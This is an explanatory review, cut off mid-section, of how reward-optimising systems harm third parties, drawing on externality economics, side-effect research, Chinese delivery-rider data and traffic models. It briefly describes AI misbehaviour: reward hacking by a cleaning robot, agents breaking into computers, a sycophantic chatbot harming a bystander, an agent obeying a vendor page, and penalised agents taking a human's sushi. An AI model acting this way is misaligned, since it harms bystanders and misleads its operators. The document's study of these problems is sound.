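# Harm to third parties from systems that optimise a reward: predicting, measuring and reducing it

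## What a reward leaves out and who bears the cost

Many everyday computer systems are designed to increase one measured quantity, the reward. Navigation apps choose routes that save their drivers time, social media feeds choose posts that draw clicks, and rent-setting software recommends rents that bring landlords more revenue. Such systems also affect people the reward does not count, such as residents of a side street that fills with through traffic, tenants, the other person in a quarrel that someone describes to a chatbot, and owners of the computers that AI agents broke into in 2026. Economists use the term "externality" for a harm or benefit to someone who had no part in the decision that caused it.

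Computer scientists and economists have mostly studied harm to third parties separately. Computer scientists study why an optimised system ignores whatever its reward omits. Economists have argued for about a century over who should pay when one party's business harms a bystander.

### How a system comes to maximise a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent finds itself in some state, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. The rule that assigns an action to each state is its policy, and training adjusts the policy so that the total reward goes up. An action taken now can open or close off rewards later, so most methods also estimate a value function, the total future reward the agent can expect from a given state. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give the standard definition:

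V^π(s) = E_π [ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ], starting from state s

Here π is the policy, E the average over everything that might happen, r₁, r₂ and r₃ the rewards at the following steps, and γ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1 to the value. The sum includes only rewards. If the reward has no term for the neighbour's garden, and the garden's condition doesn't affect later rewards, two states that differ only in whether the garden is ruined have the same value.

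Many commercial systems also end up optimising a measure without using reinforcement learning. In an A/B test, a company shows the current version of a product to one random group of users and a changed version to another, compares a measure such as clicks or purchases, and keeps the version that scores higher. One test changes little, but a company that runs hundreds of them on the same measure, and keeps the winner each time, pushes the product towards whatever raises that measure, even if no engineer ever wrote "maximise clicks" in the code. Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) argue in *POTs* that this continuous experimentation means the provider is optimising the whole service, not just one algorithm inside it.

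A company usually optimises for an objective that combines a reward with penalties or constraints. A feed, for example, might maximise clicks, minus a penalty for posts that users report, subject to a ban on illegal content. A harm that appears nowhere in the objective has no influence on what the system does.

### Indifference to everything else

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", a formulation that later researchers took up. Their example is a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because going around takes longer and the objective gives the vase no value.

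"Indifference" here means that the reward formula leaves out the vase. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for the straight path, which breaks the vase, and 9.9 for the detour. The straight path scores a tenth of a point higher whether the vase is worthless or an heirloom. This is why Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent may accept major disruption for a tiny advantage at its task.

A designer can subtract points for breaking the vase and for any other hazard they think of, but a real building has a great many hazards. The robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall. Researchers use the term side effects for changes in the world that the objective neither requires nor counts. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a disruption is more likely to make things worse than better.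 This argument rests on plausibility rather than measurement, and it is weaker for people whom the existing arrangement serves badly.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distinguishes side effects from reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the job. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes. The office would still be dirty, so the robot's owner would want the problem fixed. A side effect can occur even when the job is done, as when a robot breaks a vase while moving a box to where its owner wants it. If the vase belonged to a stranger, the owner may have no complaint.

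Side effects can occur without robots. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) imagine a company that assigns its staff time slots at the water cooler. Waiting times fall, but staff chat less, which in time makes them less willing to work together. The company at least suffers the consequences of its own plan and has a chance to notice them.

### Operators, users and third parties

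The operator is the company or person who builds or runs a system and chooses its objective. The user is the person or firm the system is meant to serve. Anyone else the system affects is a third party. One person can hold more than one of these roles. For example, a driver is a user of a navigation app when she follows it to work, and a third party when she is at home and it routes other drivers down her street.

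Harm to users, such as when a feed keeps someone scrolling until three in the morning, is a separate subject with a large literature. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), on the emotional effects of chatbots, separates this individual level, which includes dependence on the chatbot and self-harm, from a third-party level, where the harm is a by-product of how the chatbot changes its user's conduct towards other people. For example, a chatbot that tends to agree with its user (sycophancy) may confirm a man's belief that his sister has wronged him. The sister is harmed by how he then treats her, though she may never have used the chatbot. Kulynych and colleagues, by contrast, use "externality" for serious repercussions on users and non-users alike, so their examples include addiction as well as damage to neighbourhoods.

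Deliberate misuse is also a different problem. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write deceptive emails harms third parties on purpose, and the remedy is to keep the tool from him or to catch him. *AI Security Map* (2025) has a separate category for physical, psychological and financial harm to "non-consumers" of AI, but the abuses it lists there include military use, disinformation and cyber attacks. A navigation app that nobody has attacked or abused fits awkwardly into this scheme, because its drivers want to get home and its operator wants them to arrive sooner.

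An operator without malice may still know about the harm it causes. Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended harm from poor design. Nokhiz and colleagues trace the bad results of optimisation to ignorance, error and putting short-term goals first, and an operator can knowingly put short-term goals first. The harm is no longer an accident once a company learns what its reward does to a side street and keeps the reward because the numbers are good.

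People about whom a system makes decisions are a borderline case. A loan applicant is a third party by the definition above, because the bank's credit-scoring software serves the bank. But the applicant fills in a form, appears in the bank's data, and knows that somebody decided something. Research on algorithmic fairness concentrates on people in this position. Kulynych and colleagues show how these people can come to resemble less visible third parties. For example, police software that spreads mistaken patrol dispatches evenly over all districts would pass its fairness test, but minorities might still receive too many patrols overall, because the test does not measure the total.

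### What economists mean by an externality

In *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Pigou described a situation in which A sells a service to B and incidentally harms other people, who have no practical way to make A compensate them. The effect can also be a benefit, as when a lamp at a private front door lights the street. In his example of factory smoke, the neighbours bear the cost of damaged buildings and vegetables, extra laundry and extra artificial light, none of which appears in the factory's accounts. The factory owner therefore gains more from each additional pound of investment than society does, and invests too much. The same description fits a navigation app, with the operator as A, the user as B and third parties as the neighbours.

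Pigou concluded that a better contract between A and B cannot solve the problem, because the harm falls on people outside the contract. By the same reasoning, clearer terms of service or a more satisfied user will not help the resident of the side street.

Internalising a cost means making the decision-maker bear it or take it into account. Pigou mentions a landowner whose game-keeping lets rabbits overrun the neighbouring farm. The landowner loses nothing if the farmer is a stranger, but if the farmer is his tenant, the damage lowers the rent he receives, which gives him a reason to keep the rabbits down.

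Where no such link exists, the state can create one with a charge. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. If another mile of driving does two pence of damage to the road, the tax is two pence a mile. People then drive only when the trip is worth more to them than the damage it does, which reduces the harm but seldom to zero. Pigou's example was Britain's petrol duty and motor-car licence tax, whose proceeds went to the roads, though he thought it a very incomplete application of the principle.

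The operator of an optimised system can internalise a cost literally, by adding a term for it to the objective. A tax or a damages award charges the operator, so it changes the system's behaviour only if the operator then changes the objective or restricts the system, a step that the factory did not have.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued against the assumption that whoever causes a harm should always pay for it. He saw the harm as reciprocal, because protecting the neighbours from a factory harms the factory, and he thought we should ask which harm is more serious. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray into a farmer's crops, which are worth $1 a ton. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year and three destroy 6, so the third steer does $3 of damage a year.

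If the law makes the rancher liable, he pays $3 in damages for keeping the third steer. If he isn't liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give the steer up, and he forgoes that money if he keeps it. The third steer costs him $3 either way, so he keeps it only if it brings in more than that. Liability therefore affects who ends up richer but not the size of the herd.

All this depends on bargaining that costs nothing, a condition Coase himself called very unrealistic. To strike a deal, he noted, people have to find out whom to deal with, tell them so, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it. Two neighbours can manage this, but Coase thought direct government regulation might work better for smoke that affects "a vast number of people". Third parties to an optimised system usually can't take the first step of finding out whom to deal with. The sister in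 the quarrel may not know that a chatbot was involved, and the chatbot's operator does not know that she exists.

Some losses to outsiders are not social costs. Pigou pointed out that when electric lighting took customers from the gasworks, the gasworks' loss was matched by what customers gained from lower prices, and he thought it a fallacy to count that loss against the new technology. The same mistake is possible with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers one that orders supplies for a company, and lists the outsiders whom the order affects: the vendor, a rival of the vendor, the manufacturer, and workers whose safety may depend on the item. A worker's injury is a cost to society, whereas the rival's lost sale mostly moves money from one firm to another. Rent software raises the same difficulty,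 since a tenant's higher rent is also a landlord's income.

### Where the two ideas meet

Amodei and colleagues connected side effects to economics in a short passage on systems with several agents. They wrote that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which is what people really care about. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no reason to prevent it.

Measuring side effects can also miss some harm to third parties. By definition, a side effect is something the objective does not count, but some third parties are harmed by what it does count. Rent software, for example, is designed to raise rents, so a penalty on side effects would not discourage the increases.

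Much of the later technical work continued to use the proxy. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues observed in 2021 that some recent methods judged an agent's side effects only by what the agent itself could still do afterwards. They argued for considering the welfare of others in the environment, and noted that what benefits one party may harm another.

Kulynych and colleagues give the link a mathematical form, and they begin with a provider who means well. The provider chooses settings θ to raise both its own gain U(θ) and its estimate of the benefit to society, B̂(θ). The true benefit is B(θ). Call the settings it picks θ*, and the settings it would have picked with the true B in hand θ°. The externality is the difference

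ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°)

and a negative ΔB means harm. Take a home-rental platform with two possible settings that earn it the same money (the numbers are invented). One gives guests a benefit of 10 and costs the neighbourhood 8; the other gives guests 7 and costs the neighbourhood nothing. A provider that counts only guests compares 10 with 7 and picks the first. The true totals are 2 and 7, so ΔB is −5. Greed plays no part in this result, which follows from the list of people whose benefit went into B̂.

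They also prove, for one class of well-behaved functions, that ΔB grows roughly with the square of a small error in B̂, so doubling the error about quadruples the damage. This is reassuring about slight mistakes in estimating what users want, but the result does not cover an error as large as leaving out everyone who is not a user.

### Small effects, many decisions, no record

The harms of an optimised reward are often too small to notice one at a time, unlike a visible externality such as factory smoke. If each of ten million automated decisions a day takes two seconds of an outsider's time, nobody complains, but the total is more than 5,500 hours a day. Recommendations can also add up to harm when one system gives millions of people the same kind on the same morning. Amodei and colleagues thought in 2016 that systems which only make recommendations to humans have relatively limited potential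 to cause harm, compared with systems that control things directly. That is probably right for a single recommendation, but it overlooks the combined effect.

When AI agents act directly, responsibility for harm is also harder to assign, because many people and systems contribute to each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* traces a harmful order back to the vendor's web page, the search step that retrieved it, the model that followed it, the company that gave the agent authority to buy, and a review cycle that let the order repeat. It argues that no liability rule can work without a record of that chain, because nobody can trace the harm to an actor.

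Operators rely mainly on the usage log, the record of what users did, and an A/B test typically compares groups of users drawn from that log. The side street's residents do not appear in it, so even a large, properly randomised and error-free test can show a gain of 30 seconds per trip while containing no information about the people harmed by the change. Users who dislike a product can leave, and the operator sees the departure in its figures. Third parties have no account to close, so their dissatisfaction does not appear there.

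Some other harms from AI are much easier to measure. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) note that the people who cause AI's social harms are generally not the people who suffer them, and one of their main examples is the electricity that data centres use. In Ohio, the utility AEP told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Utilities meter electricity and water, so a regulator who wants to charge for them has figures to start from, even if separating AI's share from the rest is hard. Before anyone can measure minutes lost on a side street, or the harm from a quarrel that a chatbot made worse, they have to work out whom to ask and what to count.

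## Listing who is affected and predicting what the reward will do to them

An operator who wants to prevent harm to third parties has to list them before launch, because they will not appear in the usage log afterwards. The operator then has to predict whether optimising the reward will help or harm each group, and roughly by how much. Both steps need few resources compared with a field experiment, and they depend as much on judgement as on calculation.

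### Starting from the world, not the program

Kulynych and colleagues borrow the software engineer Michael Jackson's distinction between the machine and the world it acts on. The machine is the program and its data, and the world is the part of reality that people install the machine to change. The two overlap only in what Jackson called shared phenomena, the things the machine can sense or affect. For a navigation app, these are the phone positions and speeds it receives and the routes it suggests. Engine noise in a bedroom on a side street is part of the world but not a shared phenomenon, so even a careful study of the app's data won't reveal it.

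Engineers write a specification mostly in terms of phenomena shared by the machine and the world. A requirement, in Jackson's sense, describes how the world should be once the machine is running. Engineers expect a machine that meets the specification to satisfy the requirement because they make assumptions about how the world already behaves, for instance that a quiet street has room for more cars. If that assumption is false, the app can meet its specification and the street can still jam.

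Ordinary testing finds bugs by comparing a program with its specification, but most harm to third parties comes from a requirement that nobody wrote down. The list of affected people therefore has to start with what each output changes in the world and who lives with that change, whether or not any sensor records it. It also has to include people affected by the system's inputs. Kulynych and colleagues point out that even a repair to an unfair system can create a new harm if it requires data about more people, who then lose some privacy.

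### Whom to put on the list

Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed value-sensitive design from the 1990s onwards. The method distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without interacting with it. A doctor who types into a hospital's record system is a direct stakeholder, and the patient is an indirect one. Indirect stakeholders are close to what we have called third parties.

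Nokhiz and colleagues instead define internal stakeholders as the people who set the objective and its constraints, and external stakeholders as people whose goals the objective leaves out. In their example of an office water cooler, the employees are external even though they drink the water, because management never included the employees' wish to chat in the objective. When a company uses software to choose whom to interview, the managers and teams are internal, while the candidates and regulators are external. In a third example, an aggressive sales campaign, customers and competitors are external.

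Each division covers people the other can miss. Friedman's covers everyone who never appears in the log, and the one by Nokhiz and colleagues also covers users whom the objective neglects. To make a workable list, an analyst can ask two questions about each group: do they use the system, and does the objective include anything they care about? Residents of the side street don't use the system, and the objective includes nothing they care about.

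Nokhiz and colleagues turn their division into a procedure. The analyst writes out the original objective and whose goals it contains, lists everybody else it affects, and sorts the effects into drawbacks and benefits. Fewer chats at the water cooler, for example, might benefit employees by giving them more privacy. The analyst then identifies the cause before choosing a way to quantify the effects, considering how they feed back on one another, and deciding at what level of the organisation to correct them.

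The weak point is listing who is affected. In their three examples, Nokhiz and colleagues identify the external stakeholders from existing research on offices, hiring and marketing. A company with a new kind of product won't have such research. They concede that their framework is not a full method for finding everyone affected.

No list of affected people is complete, so it matters how an operator decides where to stop. In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) proposes that designers state three things before a system acts: whose consequences count, over what period, and which losses are irreversible. Designers may set any of these narrowly if they record and justify the decision. His example is a social media feed whose engagement objective omits the welfare of non-users affected by misinformation and polarisation. This is a position paper and reports no experiments. The recording rule is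 still sensible, because it lets a regulator or a neighbour dispute exclusions that designers might otherwise make without noticing.

### Four routes from a system to a third party

Going through the routes by which harm could travel is a better prompt than asking in general who might mind. Four cover most cases.

Physical effects, such as traffic moving to a different street, affect people's bodies, property and time. They usually happen in a particular place, so a map is a good place to start. For price effects, the analyst has to look at who else buys or sells in the same market. For example, a home-rental platform may raise rents for tenants who have never opened its website. Their landlords gain, so the list should record the winners alongside the losers.

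Information effects change what people believe or what others know about them. The sister in the earlier example is affected when a chatbot confirms her brother's grievance. A passer-by is affected when their image ends up in somebody's training data, even though nobody's beliefs have changed. Access effects change who gets something that a system allocates, as when no manager ever opens a candidate's application.

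One system can use several routes at once, and its effects can extend more than one step. In the water-cooler example, Nokhiz and colleagues trace the effects as far as worse service for customers. Every extra step adds people to the list and weakens the evidence that they belong on it, so it helps to record how many steps away each group is.

### Food delivery in China

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published a six-month investigation of delivery work for the two leading food-delivery platforms, Meituan and Ele.me (translated into English by Chuang, 2020). The platforms' algorithms set the time allowed for each delivery. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary (2022), riders sped and ran red lights because the time limits were unrealistic and the fines for lateness were large.

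Delivery times had been getting shorter. In *外賣騎手血汗生涯突顯市場失靈*, a newspaper column, the Hong Kong accounting professor 黃 (2020) recalls that platforms at first promised delivery within perhaps an hour, and later within 30 to 40 minutes. 黃 attributes this partly to a growing supply of riders, but mainly to machine learning that removed spare time from every stage of a delivery. According to Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020), the average delivery in 2019 took 10 minutes less than three years before. A former Meituan rider told Sixth Tone that it was often impossible to finish orders on time without running red lights.

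The customer waiting for dinner is a user. Riders are a borderline case, like the loan applicant in the previous section. The platform does not set the deadlines for the riders' benefit, but they know about the deadlines, appear in the platform's data and can quit. Their position is weaker than an employee's because intermediary companies such as Quhuo manage them, which reduces the platforms' liability (Caixin Global, 2020).

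Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers are clearly third parties. Beijing Review's *How can food delivery people's working conditions be improved?* (2020) reports that the algorithms regularly sent riders against the traffic, down footpaths and onto highways. A rider who follows the app's directions down a footpath can hit someone there. Access may also suffer, since a footpath full of electric bikes is harder for a parent with a pushchair to use.

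Estimating how many outsiders were hurt is much harder, because published accounts differ on who is included in the best-known figure. Shanghai's traffic police reported casualties averaging one every two and a half days in the first half of 2017. True Story Award's *Takeout Delivery Drivers* (2021), an English version of the *Renwu* article, describes the casualties as deliverymen. Yao, in *Delivery riders trending for wrong reasons*, describes the same statistic as fatalities and injuries "involving delivery workers", which would include pedestrians knocked down by riders. The Nation's *China’s Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm* reports 76 injuries and deaths of drivers. Over 181 days that is one every 2.4 days, so it is evidently the same count. Both descriptions can be right only if nobody except riders was hurt in these accidents, which seems unlikely over six months.

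Other figures combine parcel couriers with food couriers. Sina Online reports 117 accidents involving parcel or food delivery in Shanghai in 2017, with 9 people killed and 134 injured. If each accident involved one courier, at least 26 of these 143 casualties were other people.

Caixin Global reports 325 accidents, with 5 deaths and 324 injuries, in the first half of 2019, again including parcel couriers. Ele.me and Meituan riders accounted for around a third each, which fits Yao's figures of 111 and 109. The same reasoning shows only that at least 4 of the 329 casualties were not couriers. The true number could be far higher, because a rider can knock someone down without falling. The totals are therefore compatible with almost any share of harm to outsiders.

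They also don't show how much harm the deadlines caused. The business was growing, so accidents would probably have gone up anyway, and a fair comparison would need accidents per delivery or per kilometre. There is better evidence of how the deadlines led to dangerous riding. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Caixin Global that shrinking time targets encouraged riders to speed and run red lights. A Shanghai traffic officer who handled violations later told City News Service much the same, and the outlet reported that violations and accidents had fallen after the introduction of a new algorithm. This fall would be expected if the old deadlines were partly to blame, though stricter policing could also produce it. Meituan has also tried replacing fines for lateness with a points system in more than 70 cities.

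The list therefore records how the reward affects pedestrians and the probable direction of the effect, and marks its size as unknown. The most useful data to request next is the police's breakdown of casualties by whether they were riding for a platform.

### What happens to whatever the reward omits

In the delivery case, a minute can be spent delivering faster or waiting at a red light, and the platform rewards only the faster delivery. Many systems have the same kind of trade-off. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of it and proves what follows.

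In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a machine a reward that depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The person is always better off with more of any attribute. But every attribute uses up a limited resource, such as time, money or attention, so beyond some point getting more of one means giving up some of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The machine increases its reward step by step until it reaches the highest score available.

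Their example is a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The feed's total value is the sum of these four attributes. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to no more than 100. Since revenue and engagement are easier to measure, the designers reward only those two.

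Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each (the starting values are invented). The squares add up to exactly 100. As the system optimises, it passes through these points:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

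The reward rises at every step. Total value rises at first, because the feed started with little revenue and plenty of diversity, but then falls below its starting level. The trade-off is worst at the last step, which raises the reward by 0.14 but lowers total value by 1.86. An operator who tested the system only between the first two rows would have good reason to be satisfied with it, because reward and total value both rise there.

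Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could score higher by lowering it a little and spending the freed resource on something the reward includes, so the optimisation would not yet have settled. By this reasoning, a system that schedules deliveries will keep cutting slack that the reward leaves out until it reaches a hard limit, such as the top speed of an electric bike.

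The size of the loss depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In the feed example the loss stops at 14.14 because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, every reward that leaves something out eventually makes the person worse off than any given level, whatever optimisation method the machine uses.

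Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has one person with one set of preferences, and they leave combining several people's preferences for later work. To apply the model to third parties such as the resident and the pedestrian, the analyst has to replace the person's utility with some total for everyone, which means deciding how much one person's minute counts against another's. The mathematics then carries over, but one of their solutions, in which the person checks the results at regular intervals and changes the reward, becomes less reliable. A person who suffers from a bad reward has a strong reason to change it, but an operator who loses nothing when the side street fills up has much less.

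The review compares attributes by their sensitivity, which is what each one is currently worth per unit of the resource it uses. In the feed example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value x is 1/(2x). At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity, so rewarding revenue is right. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop or change the reward. Improvement is guaranteed only if the machine wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for people to react. If the machine may waste resources without limit, the safest policy is to switch it off at once.

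The published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) are a useful guide to where the paper's model fails. One referee complained that the results depend mostly on the assumption that more is always better, and paraphrased the second theorem so that it sounded close to a tautology. Another pointed out that computing sensitivities requires knowing the person's true utility, which could then be used as the reward. The same referee objected to a further proposal, holding every omitted attribute constant, because the machine would have to keep cutting back any growing tree whose height the reward doesn't mention. A third thought the paper irrelevant to real systems because they have narrow tasks and their engineers test the objective before release. Such testing helps, but only with harms that the testers look for.

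The model assumes that the reward and the omitted attribute compete for the same resource, but often they don't. For example, a routing system that shortens journeys by cutting needless detours also reduces noise on the roads those detours used. The theorem also gives no rate, so an operator can't use it to predict when the damage will occur. It is most useful for checking, for each group on the list, whether what the group cares about depends on a resource the system could use to increase its reward.

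### Two roads and a toll

Predicting how large a harm will be requires a model of the particular system. Traffic is a convenient example because even a simple model with two roads includes both drivers and residents.

In this example with invented numbers, 1,000 drivers travel to work at the same hour, by either a highway or a side street. The highway always takes 20 minutes. The side street takes 20 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who choose it, so it takes 2 minutes if a tenth of them use it and 20 if all of them do. Each car on the side street also causes the residents noise, danger and delay equivalent to losing 8 minutes.

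An app that gives each driver the quickest route will send everyone down the side street (s = 1), because it is faster than the highway as long as anybody remains on the highway. Every driver then takes 20 minutes, which is no faster than if the street didn't exist, and the residents suffer harm equivalent to 8 minutes per driver.

The average cost per driver, including the residents' share, is

(1 − s)·20 + s·20s + 8s = 20 − 12s + 20s²

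The first two terms are the drivers' time on the highway and on the street, and the third is the harm to residents. Adding the third term moves the minimum of the total from s = 0.5 to s = 0.3.

| Share on the side street | Drivers' time | Harm to residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 15.8 | 2.4 | 18.2 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| 0.6 | 15.2 | 4.8 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 28 |

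All figures are minutes per driver. Going from individual routing to the drivers' joint optimum saves 9 minutes, of which 5 go to the drivers and 4 to the residents, even though that optimum doesn't take the residents into account. Counting the residents as well saves another 0.8, because they gain 1.6 and the drivers lose 0.8. Most of the harm in this example therefore comes from drivers delaying each other, and an operator that only coordinated its own users would remove half of the harm to residents. The proportions would be different for a quieter or less crowded street.

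A toll can produce the best outcome without anyone directing the traffic. At s = 0.3, the street takes 6 minutes and the highway 20, so drivers are indifferent between them only if the street has a toll worth 14 minutes of their time. That toll equals the harm done by one more car on the street, which slows each of the 300 cars there by 20/1,000 of a minute, or 6 minutes in total, and does harm to residents equivalent to 8 minutes. The total delay to other drivers depends on how many cars use the street, and at s = 0.5 it is 10 minutes.

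Drivers are unlikely to welcome this toll. Those on the street drive for 6 minutes and pay a toll worth 14, and those on the highway drive for 20, so every driver is back at 20. The gain is the revenue, worth 4.2 minutes per driver, which exceeds the 2.4 minutes of harm that residents still suffer. Whether drivers or residents end up better off depends on who receives the money. Towns usually lack the power or the equipment to charge such a toll, so they use cruder measures, such as the street closures in Leonia, New Jersey, which a later section examines.

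Real drivers don't all follow an app. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) models two routes on which a fraction of drivers respond to live travel times and the rest keep to fixed habits. In the toy example, if everyone without the app stays on the highway, s is the fraction of drivers who have it. The total cost then falls from 20 minutes with no users to 18.2 when 30% of drivers have the app, returns to 20 at 60%, and reaches 28 when everybody has it. An early trial would therefore give a misleadingly good result, as with the content feed.

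Toso and colleagues find the same pattern in a more realistic model, in which each road has a limited capacity. Heavy use of an app is likely to make the network less efficient when drivers follow its advice closely. They also find that when the app sends more cars towards a route than the route can take, the surplus gets stuck at the entrance, even though the two roads together have room for everyone. Earlier models had missed this effect. The list of those affected therefore also includes people who live near the junction where the queue forms or need to pass it.

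Their measures of efficiency still cover only drivers. Traffic researchers commonly use the price of anarchy, which is the cost when everyone chooses selfishly divided by the lowest possible cost. In the toy example it is 20/15, or about 1.33, for drivers alone and 28/18.2, or about 1.54, with the residents included. Toso and colleagues do discuss earlier studies which found that wider use of navigation apps increases cut-through traffic on secondary roads. Cut-through traffic crosses a residential neighbourhood without starting or ending there. But someone still has to estimate how much harm the extra cars do to residents, which is the 8 minutes in the toy example.

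### How much a wrong estimate costs

Nobody knows the true figure for a real street, so it matters how much damage using a wrong one would do. Kulynych and colleagues' externality, ΔB, measures that damage. In the two-road example, a benefit is a cost with the sign reversed. Assume the operator can direct the traffic and earns the same whatever it does. If it ignores residents, it chooses s = 0.5 instead of 0.3, and the externality is 18.2 − 19 = −0.8 minutes per driver.

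Now let the operator guess that each car costs the residents h minutes, when the truth is 8. It will choose s = (20 − h)/40, and the resulting loss per driver is

(8 − h)² / 80

A guess of 0 gives a loss of 0.8 and a guess of 4 gives a loss of 0.2, so halving the error removes three quarters of the loss. An operator with only a rough idea of the harm should therefore still enter a number, since a guess that is half right gets most of the benefit. The exception is when the harm could be large enough to require a different kind of decision. If each car does 20 minutes of harm or more, the best share is zero and the street should be closed to through traffic.

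The error is squared because the curve is almost flat near its best point, so a small move away from that point adds very little loss, and each further move adds more than the last. The mistake in s is proportional to the error in h, and the loss is proportional to the square of the mistake in s. The more general result by Kulynych and colleagues relies on the same shape, and also on the operator's choice being close to the best one by its own estimate of the benefit. In the two-road example the rule holds exactly, even for an operator that leaves the residents out altogether, because the curve is a perfect parabola. On a real street the harm might jump at some point, for instance when an ambulance can no longer get through, and a calculation based on small errors would not predict that jump.

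A small error in the reward can also be disastrous if it makes an entirely different behaviour the best one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that must pass through an intermediate state to reach its goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward M, but the system then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the designer mistakenly attaches a reward of M/20 to the intermediate state, which is useful only as a means. With M = 100 and a round trip of 1,000 steps (invented figures), going for the goal earns an average of about 0.1 per step, whereas staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The system therefore stays there and never reaches the goal, so all the value is lost.

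An analyst can check whether a rough figure for each omitted cost is good enough by running the prediction with several different guesses. In the two-road example, the chosen share falls gradually from 0.5 to 0 as the guess rises from 0 to 20, so a rough figure is good enough. If the system's behaviour instead changes abruptly between two guesses, the analyst needs a more precise figure, and the measurement budget should go to that cost first.

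Under the definition by Kulynych and colleagues, the externality is zero when no other setting would give a better total, even if people are still harmed. At s = 0.3 it is zero, yet the residents bear 2.4 minutes of harm per driver, or 40 hours every morning for the whole street. They may reasonably think that a zero externality is not the same as being left alone. Correct information also doesn't help when the system's aim is itself the problem. Kulynych and colleagues note that a face-recognition system for surveillance could work equally well on every skin colour and still take away the whole population's privacy. For some systems, no setting gives everyone an acceptable minimum, and predicting this is a reason not to build them.

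## Putting third parties' costs into the objective

An operator who can estimate a harm, even roughly, can subtract that estimate from the objective or forbid the actions that cause the harm. Early technical researchers tried to do without such estimates. They gave the agent a general penalty for changing its surroundings, hoping this would also protect the people nearby. Later methods count the effects on other people directly. This suits third parties better, but someone must then decide what those people value and how much weight to give them.

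### Penalties for changing the surroundings

An impact measure is a penalty that discourages an agent from changing its surroundings more than its task needs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

r − β·d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far s is from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

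The simplest choice of d depends on whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which averages the loss of access over every possible state x:

d(s; s′) = average over x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

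In the basic version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. An invented example is a room with three vases in which nothing else can change. The room has eight possible states. Breaking one vase puts four of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all three gives 0.875. Each further vase adds half as much as the one before, so in a larger room the tenth would add only about 0.001. A system that did the same damage to many people would incur almost no penalty for harming the later ones. The 2018 paper suggests weighting some states more heavily than others, which could reduce this problem.

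Attainable utility preservation, a method by Alexander Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of other reward functions. The penalty is the average change in how much reward the agent could get from each function if it switched to pursuing that one. Gains and losses both count, so the agent is penalised for acquiring new abilities as well as for losing old ones.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) assumes that somebody will give the agent another, unknown task in the same place. Each possible future task is to reach one particular state, and all are equally likely. The agent earns a bonus based on how quickly it could complete these tasks on average. If it breaks a vase, it loses the part of the bonus that came from tasks such as putting flowers in it.

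### What to compare with

A penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline can penalise an agent for changes that would have happened without it. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated grid of squares that an agent moves through one step at a time. A conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry human, who is the third party, while the agent walks to a goal elsewhere. On a scale where 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties, measured against the starting state, scored 0. They took the sushi off the belt, because once somebody eats it the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. The penalties therefore made the agents treat the human worse.

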